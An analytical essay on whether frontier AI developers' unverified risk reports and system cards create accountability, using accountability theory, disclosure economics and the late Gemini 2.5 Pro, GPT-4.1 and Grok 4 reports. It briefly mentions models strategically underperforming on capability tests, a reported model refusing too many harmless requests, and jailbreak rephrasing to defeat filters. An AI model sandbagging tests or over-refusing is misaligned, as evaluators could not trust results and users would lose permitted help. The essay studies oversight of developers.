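# Transparency Reports on Catastrophic AI Risk: Does Disclosure Without Verification Produce Accountability?

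## Risk reports, accountability and verification: what the terms mean

In a transparency report on catastrophic AI risk, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) describes a model, gives the results of its tests for dangerous abilities and explains what it has done to contain them. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or injury or of very large damage. California's SB 53, one of the laws that now require such reports, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage. In most cases, nobody outside the company checks the report. It is hard to settle whether such reports make developers answerable for their conduct when people use "transparency", "accountability" and "audit" to mean roughly the same thing.

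The reports have several names. A system card (or model card) appears with a new model and often also serves as its transparency report. A safety framework sets out in advance how the developer will assess risks and what it will do if a model reaches some threshold of danger. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also publishes a periodic risk report, in which it makes a case for how large the catastrophic risk from its models is. Anthropic (2026) keeps a web page of short summaries that refer readers to the full cards.

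### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, starts from what the model can do. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making known weapons, and CB-2 covers those relevant to making new ones. It places Opus 5.5 at CB-1 because the model's results differed only modestly from those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 did no better on several weaknesses that had already kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2. Anthropic judges Opus 5.5 to be level with Mythos 5.1 or slightly above it in AI research, but far from able to replace the company's own scientists and engineers. It also reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

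Anthropic uses results like these to judge risk. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as "low" and refers readers to its August 2026 risk report for the reasons. Its wording was more confident in July. In the *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that it had judged the alignment risk of another model, Claude Fable 5, "very low", and relied on the point that Opus 5 was not more capable overall. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it then wrote of "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Outsiders can see that the wording changed, but they cannot readily rerun the judgement because the public version of the August report is redacted.

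Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, but with a wider margin against jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request to get past the safeguards). Anthropic says the wider margin is temporary, while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests the filters block by mistake. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

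Some of the results are unflattering. In long conversations the model did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and on influence operations, and when Anthropic ran it as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. An advertisement would have left these results out, so including them is some evidence of candor. Still, Anthropic chose the tests, the comparison models and the wording.

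Outside testing gets less space. On AI research ability, Anthropic states that external testing produced findings consistent with its own, which means that the testers did not contradict the company. The terms of the testers' access determine how much they saw and whether they could have found any contradiction that existed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

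Other developers organise their cards similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities; threat modelling and safeguards; and OpenAI's internal use of the models.

### Accountability

The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens uses the term only when all of these elements are present.

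A system card on a public website meets only part of this definition. It involves an actor and some explanation, but Bovens excludes merely providing information to the general public. The explanation has to go to a particular forum, which must be able to ask questions about it. Four days after OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through it section by section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. His scrutiny may be useful, but publishing the card does not oblige OpenAI to reply to him.

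Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens insists on it, because without it he sees only a "non-committal provision of information". He counts fines and criminal penalties as consequences, but also a ruined public image or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An audit office can expose waste without any power to stop it, and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. For AI, one body could likewise examine the evidence and a different one punish.

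Bovens wrote about European public institutions, and his scheme fits a private company imperfectly because a developer has no minister above it and no voters. I think the scheme still applies, because he does not require the forum to be the actor's superior. Courts and professional bodies, for example, hold people to account without having delegated anything to them.

In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, published the same year, Jonathan Fox questioned the assumption that openness produces accountability. He argued that transparency works through shame and that the shameless may not mind exposure. He called transparency "clear" when it reveals how an institution behaves and "opaque" when it only releases documents. He called accountability "soft" when the institution has to answer for its conduct and "hard" when it can also be sanctioned. The two distinctions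 are independent, so a developer might reveal a great deal about its conduct without having to answer to anyone, or face a heavy fine for failing to publish a document that reveals almost nothing.

### Disclosure, evaluation, verification and audit

Disclosure means that the developer itself publishes information. The definitions of the other terms come from Brundage and colleagues. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Its purpose is to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. The frontier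 AI audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover both, and would be carried out by an outside party with deep access to non-public information.

The verification that matters for accountability is a check by someone outside the company who can see the evidence. A reader who doubts the company learns little when it confirms its own figures.

Verification means checking a developer's claims, which an outside evaluation may not do. If an outside laboratory tests a new model on virology questions and publishes a score, the result may be valuable, but it doesn't show whether the developer's staff tested the model with its safety training removed, as the developer claims. Verification may confirm that the developer ran the three tests it listed, even if three were far too few. Judging whether the tests were sufficient requires a standard, which an audit adds.

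The standard is currently a weak point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure written commitments rather than practice, and the benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries with decades of accidents behind them. The vague language in the frameworks is harder to excuse. Most of the companies qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". An auditor could never show that a company had broken a promise that it "may consider" a pause.

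Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot replace outside access. Public information seldom shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, and some details should stay secret because they would help an attacker. Several of these researchers work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the problem exists regardless of their interest, because the company has the evidence and a motive to interpret it favourably, while most outside critics have neither. Audits also differ in how much they rely on trust, so the same paper proposes four levels of assurance.

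### Three kinds of claim

What an outsider can check depends heavily on what a claim is about.

Claims about what a model can do are the easiest for outsiders to test, at least once the model is on sale. If the developer reports that the model solves a certain class of problem, anyone with an account can try it. But the claims that matter for catastrophe are mostly negative, such as Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 abilities, and these are harder to test. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. Brundage and colleagues add that more capable systems may strategically underperform. Customers also use the model with its safeguards on, so they cannot easily tell whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it.

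Claims about how well safeguards work have a different asymmetry. One successful jailbreak refutes a claim that nobody can bypass them, but even a thousand failed attempts do not prove it. A developer's statement that it found no evidence of a bypass is only as reliable as the search behind it. The developer also has a legitimate reason to withhold details, since a full description of a filter would help people evade it.

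Testing a public product cannot verify claims about what the developer does internally. These include Anthropic's statement about the pace of its own research, and anything a developer writes about protecting a model from theft, using unreleased models, or following its own framework before a launch. Checking these claims requires records and interviews with staff.

A judgement such as "low risk" usually depends on three claims: that the model cannot do the worst things, that the safeguards stop most of the other harm it could do, and that the company runs the model and safeguards as described. An outside test of the model's abilities supports only the first claim.

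### An invented example

A developer might state as plain fact in a system card that "our filter blocks dangerous biology requests". This claim about a safeguard leaves open which requests count as dangerous, whether the filter covers every product or only the public chat service, whether some customers are exempt, and, most importantly, what "blocks" means.

The claim that a filter blocks dangerous requests can be true of the average request but false of a determined attacker, the person the filter is meant to stop. Suppose the filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, which in ordinary speech counts as blocking them. If one person tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of slipping through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from refusals, which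 raises the probability, and developers close suspicious accounts, which lowers it.

Several parties might question the developer about it, with very different means.

| Who asks | Evidence within reach | What could follow if the sentence is false |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher or journalist with an ordinary account | Replies to their own requests | Bad publicity, perhaps a repair |
| An outside tester under contract | Results from a large set of requests, perhaps with the filter on and off | A finding whose publication the developer may be able to influence |
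| An auditor with access to records | Test results, logs, exemptions, settings for each product, interviews with staff | An adverse finding to the board, the public or a regulator |
| A regulator or court | Whatever the law allows it to demand | A fine or an order, if the law covers the statement |

The researcher can embarrass the developer with a single dangerous answer, but cannot tell whether it was a rare failure or happened because someone had switched off a filter. The auditor can use the logs to find out, but only for the period they cover. Filters change, as Anthropic's temporary cyber margin illustrates, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The auditor may also have no power to act on a bad finding beyond reporting it.

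The regulator has that power in principle. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the legal definition of a violation remains unclear. When a sentence is this vague, the developer could reasonably reply that "blocks" never meant "always blocks". If the developer had written that a named version of the filter stopped 970 of 1,000 requests written by outside biologists, on every public product and on a given date, the regulator could check the number and, if it was wrong, prove the statement false.

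## How a report that nobody checks could still discipline a developer

Even without outside verification, a report can change how a developer behaves if the developer expects to pay for a false or alarming one. The argument needs four premises:

1. The report carries information, so that a reader can better tell a dangerous developer from a safe one.
2. Some reader can act on it, for example by buying elsewhere, resigning, suing or passing a law.
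3. If the report is false, the truth will probably come out.
4. When the truth comes out, the developer loses more than it gained.

A truthful report would push the developer towards safer conduct if it informed readers and they acted on what they learned. The developer would report truthfully if false statements could be exposed and exposure would harm it.

### The case for publishing anyway

A published report leaves a dated record that anyone can compare with the developer's later statements. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. Six weeks later it amended the prospectus for its share offering and told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Both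 statements can be true, because the card described the present and the prospectus concerned future models, but readers can still ask what changed.

The record is also useful to employees, rivals and legislators. If a company has publicly claimed that a filter covers every customer, an engineer who notices that it is off for some of them has evidence of a false statement, not just a worry. Rivals have the skill to rerun published tests and a commercial reason to look for exaggeration. They can also copy a safeguard that works, though they may equally learn that a competitor gets away with doing less. Legislators learn what companies can measure and can then require those measurements from companies that don't make them.

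Publishing a report is also easier than arranging an audit, because it requires no outside experts and no access to secrets. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, count the shortage of qualified auditors among the most urgent obstacles and consider the two highest of their four assurance levels not yet feasible. A defender of plain disclosure can fairly say that a report now is better than a deeper audit that nobody can yet carry out, but this argument doesn't apply to the lowest level, which corresponds to the best of current practice.

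### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a company might reveal even unflattering facts when no law requires it to. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a seller withholds is unfavourable to his product. The seller in this kind of model can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever he shows them.

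Suppose ten developers have risk levels from 1 (safest) to 10, one at each level. Each knows its own level, can prove it for free, and wants customers to think it is as low as possible. Customers know only that there is one developer at each level. If all ten stay silent, customers assume the average, 5.5, so developers 1 to 5 do better by proving their levels. Customers can then work out that the silent ones are 6 to 10, with an average of 8, so developers 6 and 7 prove their levels too. That leaves 8, 9 and 10, with an average of 9, so developer 8 does the same. Customers would now assume 9.5 for the last two, so developer 9 also proves its level. Only developer 10 is still silent, so customers know its level without a report. Economists call this process unravelling.

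Disclosure stops early if providing proof harms a developer. If the harm is as bad as seeming 1.25 levels more dangerous, developers 1 to 7 still come forward, but 8, 9 and 10 stay silent and customers cannot tell them apart. The harm to a frontier developer could be real, since the evidence for a safeguard may help attackers and rivals.

Unravelling also stops early if customers don't know whether a developer has the information at all. Suppose each of the ten had an even chance of never having run the relevant test. The untested ones are silent for an innocent reason, and their average level is 5.5. Tested developers at levels 7 to 10 can now hide among them. The chance that a developer ran the test and is at one of those four levels is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the average of those levels is 8.5, so customers should put a silent developer at

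(0.5 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 8.5) / 0.7 ≈ 6.4.

Developer 10 is taken for a 6.4, while developer 6 still prefers to prove its level. If a rule made every developer list the tests it ran, and the lists were honest, developers could no longer hide this way.

Real readers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of the game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, as expected, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Professional buyers may be warier than participants in an experiment, but readers of reports on catastrophic risk get almost no such feedback, because catastrophes are rare and a developer's true level of risk seldom becomes known.

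### When any developer can claim level 1

Unravelling depends most of all on proof, which an unchecked report lacks. If the same ten developers can publish any number they like, developer 10 will claim level 1 just as developer 1 does, because a false claim carries no penalty and helps if anyone believes it. Sensible customers ignore all ten claims and go back to assuming 5.5, so they know no more than they did when all ten were silent. The safest developer loses most, because it can no longer earn any credit for being safe.

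Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when it carries no direct expense or penalty for the speaker and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such statements can still convey information when the speaker's and listener's interests partly align, but the speaker reveals only the range in which the truth lies, not the exact value.

Suppose ten developers are numbered by risk, from 1 (safest) to 10, and each wants customers to think it one level safer than it is, but no more, perhaps because customers who trusted it too much would use its model carelessly and blame it for the results. Customers can't trust exact numbers, since developer 6 would claim to be a 5, but they can trust a choice between two words, because no developer gains by choosing the wrong one. Developers 1 to 7 call their risk "lower", which customers take to mean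 4 on average, and developers 8 to 10 call it "higher", which customers take to mean 9. Developer 7 wants to pass for a 6, so it says "lower", which is two levels off, rather than "higher", which is three levels off. Developer 8 wants to pass for a 7, so it admits to "higher", which is two levels off, because "lower" is three levels off.

The more a developer's interests diverge from its readers', the less it can convey to them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who shares its interests, but that every message is "babbling", unconnected to the truth, when their interests are directly opposed.

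Frontier developers fall somewhere between these limits. They don't want a catastrophe either, and in that respect their interests match the public's far more than a salesman's match a buyer's. Their interests diverge from the public's over how much risk is worth taking to launch before a rival, because the developer keeps the revenue while other people would bear most of the harm. Readers therefore have some reason to believe a broad category such as "low", and better reason to believe an admission that hurts the developer, such as Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low". They have less reason to trust a fine distinction in the developer's favour. Even an admission can be tactical, since admitting a few small problems may make reassurance about large risks more convincing.

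Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) begins with a company that shows prospective shareholders an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by its bankers and an impressive demonstration of its technology. A system card without outside verification is closest to the demonstration, which may be genuine and still tell the audience little about what the company chose not to show. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) makes a similar point about the output of AI products. When users can easily switch products, a firm may attract more of them by seeming trustworthy than by giving them information they can easily check. The argument is theoretical and concerns the answers models give, but a developer could face the same temptation when it writes a risk report.

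Most real reports can't be proven true, but faking them has consequences. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum, ordered by how much the sender loses by lying. Where AI reports fall on it depends on how often false ones are discovered and what happens then.

### Who can act on a report

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil concluded in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure laws change behaviour only when people use the information in their routine decisions and companies notice and respond to those people's choices. One of their successful examples is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants display in the window. Diners see the grade when they choose where to eat, and an owner with a poor grade notices the lost customers. However, public inspectors award the grade, so the example does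 not show that a grade the restaurant gave itself would work as well.

A long technical document on a developer's website fits much less easily into anyone's routine. Business customers are the most promising audience. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports, citing the prospectus, that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that many large clients had no long-term contract, so they could leave quickly. But they may have little reason to, because a model that helps somebody build a weapon mostly harms people who never bought it, unlike a dirty kitchen, which makes the diner ill. Brundage and colleagues suggest writing audit requirements into government procurement, which would make safety part of buying decisions. They also want governments to clarify what insurance covers for AI, so that insurers could use evidence about risk when setting premiums.

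Shareholders are the other obvious audience now that Anthropic is a listed company, but their power is limited. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and public shareholders can outvote neither. A public shareholder who dislikes a risk report can sell their shares. The trust is a far more important reader than the public because it could replace a majority of the board.

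Disclosing severe risks did not put Anthropic's investors off. Its prospectus has 93 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), yet its shares rose more than 34 per cent on their first day (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Investors may already have known about these risks, and they might react quite differently to proof that the company had lied. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law produces information for people deciding whether to buy shares, who need to know different things from the public.

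### How a false report might come to light

A false report can be exposed without an audit. Other methods can check different claims, and claims about a developer's internal conduct are the hardest to check.

| Route | What the model can do | How well safeguards work | What the developer does internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of released models | Yes, though safeguards may hide dangerous abilities | Yes, if the testers find a bypass | No |
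| Whistleblowers | Yes, if they saw the results | Yes | Yes |
| Incidents | Sometimes | Yes, but after the event | Only if investigators get the records |
| Securities law | If the claim matters to investors | If the claim matters to investors | If the claim matters to investors |
| Consumer-protection law | If the claim helped sell the product | If the claim helped sell the product | Rarely |

Outside testing is the quickest of these because it can begin on the day of release. But testers may fear legal trouble for trying to break a company's safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith research.

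Whistleblowers can also report on models that the developer uses only internally, and SB 53 legally protects some of them. But an employee may see only part of the evidence, and speaking up may end a career. The share listing adds a financial reason for silence. Most existing holders of Anthropic shares cannot sell for up to 180 days, The Tech Portal reports, although employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. An employee who exposed a false report during those months could lower the value of shares they could not yet sell. Some staff do speak publicly. According to the website The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, who had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety, left and said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. His account is evidence of pressure inside the company, but it does not show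 that any particular claim in a report was false.

Incidents test safeguards under real conditions. Anthropic said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets, with a few successes (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). This would refute a claim that the safeguards stopped all such misuse. But Anthropic itself detected and announced the misuse, so outsiders again depended on its candour. Small incidents can warn people before a large one. A catastrophe would also expose a false report, but by then the report would have failed at its purpose.

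Securities law gives a developer a stronger reason to be accurate. A US company can be liable for a materially false statement in a prospectus even if it did not mean to deceive. An investor suing over a statement in a system card would normally have to prove intent or recklessness. The State of AI argues that Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk for years, because the talk set it apart from its competitors, whereas it wrote its prospectus under legal liability. The warning about accelerated progress fits that argument, and it concerns internal work that outside tests do not cover.

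Careful wording also protects the company. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic described its release decisions as judgement calls and did not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe. To prove that Anthropic broke this promise, a plaintiff would have to show that the company lacked confidence when it released a model. Securities law also applies unevenly to developers. SpaceX, which also develops AI, listed in June, while Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* puts OpenAI's listing in 2027.

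Consumer-protection law also covers private companies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about something relevant to their choice. A false claim that "our filter blocks dangerous biology requests" could qualify if the developer used it to sell the product. A false statement about how the developer guards an unreleased model probably would not.

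Lawsuits that are not about the reports could also expose a developer's internal documents. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. If the case survives early motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal records, which they could then compare with the published reports.

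### What a false report would cost

Suppose a developer cares only about money. Misreporting then pays when

G > p × C,

where G is the gain from the false report, p is the chance that somebody exposes it and C is the total cost of exposure, including fines, legal bills, lost customers and any fall in the share price.

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about every eight minutes. Anthropic is close to that size. Rijo gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16,956 million, or about $1.29 billion a week, in accounts that no auditor has yet checked. If an honest report would delay the $65 billion company's launch by one week, the delay cost a full week's revenue of about $1.25 billion, and the fine were the only penalty, misreporting would gain the company 1,250 times what it risked, even if exposure were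 certain.

A full week's revenue overstates the gain, because customers would keep paying for the older models and some sales would only be delayed. If the delay cost only 1 per cent of that revenue, G would be $12.5 million. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, C would have to exceed $125 million to deter the company. Fines could reach that sum only if the regulator proved 125 separate violations and imposed the maximum for each.

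The result is different using the latest full-year accounts, the kind that US rules require an auditor to check before a share offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* gives revenue of $4,585 million for 2025, or about $88 million a week. One per cent of a week's revenue is $880,000, so a $1 million fine would have been just enough to deter the company if exposure were certain, but far too small if the chance of exposure were 10 per cent. Anthropic has grown so quickly that a fine that might have mattered in 2025 is now trivial.

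Any serious deterrent therefore has to come from the other costs. The two largest customers brought in up to about $1.1 billion in 2025, so losing one of them could cost hundreds of times the maximum fine. The effect on the share price could be even larger. Moran puts Anthropic's fully diluted value at around $2 trillion after its first day of trading. If exposure lowered that by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $20 billion. A 10 per cent chance of that loss is an expected loss of $2 billion, more than the full week's revenue. Share prices have fallen after bad disclosures before, including when emissions data from US factories were first published. But launching ahead of a rival may also raise the share price, which increases G, and nobody yet knows how investors would react to a false claim about catastrophic risk.

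A developer seldom needs to lie outright. If it promises only that it "may consider" a pause, p falls almost to zero. It can also leave out a bad result or skip the test that would produce one.

Higher penalties can make this worse if they also fall on developers that honestly report bad news. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that, without some protection from liability, developers may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help others prepare. They suggested safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reveals. A safe harbour would have to cover honest bad news but not false reassurance, and somebody would have to see the developer's evidence to tell the two apart.

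## Voluntary reporting before 2026: Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, no US law required frontier developers to publish anything about the dangers of a new model. California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so the public depended on companies' promises. The best-known dispute over those promises concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 without a safety report.

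### What the companies had promised

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The text is in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable. In paragraph VII they promised "public transparency" about how they did this, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. In paragraph VIII, which has no exception for secrets, they promised to explain how, if at all, governments, academics and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

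The only deadline in the text is for safety frameworks, which the companies had to publish by the next summit, in France. The text doesn't specify when a report on a particular model is due or how detailed it must be. Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023. It agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the results of dangerous-capability tests as far as it could responsibly disclose them (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

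Neither set of promises made anyone responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. On the day of the Seoul announcement, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the early access to models they had agreed to six months earlier. Asked when it would push for mandatory rules, the responsible UK department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

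### From release to results

In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced the model on 25 March as an "experimental version". Within days Google opened it to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because the release was experimental. She said Google wanted to try the model out in a limited way, collect feedback and publish a model card once it went into full production, though a release to everyone with a free account does not seem limited.

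Fortune also asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI. Google did not answer, though Nolan and Kahn note that it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release, and has seven numbered pages. Google included a long table of scores in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, and a short one on how often the model broke ordinary content rules. It reported running tests under its own safety framework but gave no results for them. The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

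Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suggested this might be because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had decided to hold back the results until the full release. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

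On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the short card with a 17-page one that did contain results for dangerous capabilities. The 9 May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the method most clearly. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It sets an alert threshold well below each of these levels. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

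Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it did reach the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. On a new set of security challenges, the March model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. For five weeks, the public used the model with no way of knowing that it had reached the alert threshold. Judging by these results, people would have been wrong to take Google's silence as proof of great danger or to take "we have tested it" as an all-clear.

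The longer card does not settle Bankston's question. In April Google listed the framework tests among those it ran before release, but gave no dates for them. In May it wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. A company could launch on that reasoning and finish testing the new model afterwards, and only internal records would show whether Google did so.

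Google also mentioned outside testers without naming them, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks it reported only its internal tests. Its own experts asked the model open-ended questions about biology, radiology and nuclear matters but not about chemistry, which Google said its outside testers covered. Because Google left out those testers' findings, the only chemistry results it reported were multiple-choice scores.

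Critics can claim some credit for the longer card, but probably not all of it. On 2 April, before most of the criticism, Google had already promised further documentation, and in the short card it said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The criticism may have led Google to publish the longer card sooner.

### The letter from parliamentarians

Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) reports that on 29 August a group of 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI published their letter and now lists 63 signatories. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, asks Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government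 agencies and other outside parties that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

The campaigners' case is weaker on lateness than on outside testing. The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model report, and even PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. Paragraph VIII is more of a problem for Google, because the company had promised to explain the role of outsiders and declined to do so when reporters asked directly. Google could still argue that the paragraph sets no date for the explanation, but the promise means little if the company may wait indefinitely.

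Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also answered the question it had avoided in April, saying that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute (by then renamed the AI Security Institute), but only after the public release. The other outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google did not give a timetable or a new definition of deployment in the statements TIME printed.

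The signatories could question Google and judge its conduct, as Bovens's definition of a forum requires. They came from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but they wrote as individuals, so they could not order Google to reply or fine it for refusing. The UK Parliament could have passed a law, and Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, however, the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration.

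The Seoul text gives a larger role to each company's "home government", with which the company should share details too sensitive to publish. For Google, that is the US government, which was best placed to demand answers but had little interest in doing so. The new administration had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI and was promising lighter regulation.

Journalists got more information from Google than anyone else did, obtaining the "experimental" explanation in April and the names of the testers in August. This was soft accountability, since Google answered for part of its conduct, five months after the release and with bad publicity as the only visible penalty. There is some sign that Google's practice had improved by then. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers a later model, is dated 1 August, the day Google began offering that model to subscribers.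 The letter came four weeks later, so it cannot have caused any improvement the card shows.

### Grok 4, GPT-4.1 and other late reports

OpenAI and xAI, which had signed the same commitments as Google, also released models in 2025 without a report at launch.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February | 22 days later | It had tested the product rigorously |
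| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short card after 22 days, dangerous-capability results after 34 | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | None at launch | None reported |

OpenAI's reason for not reporting on GPT-4.1 has some basis in the text of the promises. The signatories limited them to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and OpenAI pointed out that its own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI had published a safety evaluation of GPT-4o that reported some risks, all below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan observe that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. If only the single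 best model counts as frontier, a company can release a series of increasingly capable models without reporting on them, as long as it keeps a better one on sale.

xAI did not even offer a definition to argue about. In late August TIME still counted no safety report for Grok 4. The card that xAI eventually published carries the date 20 August, about six weeks after the launch.

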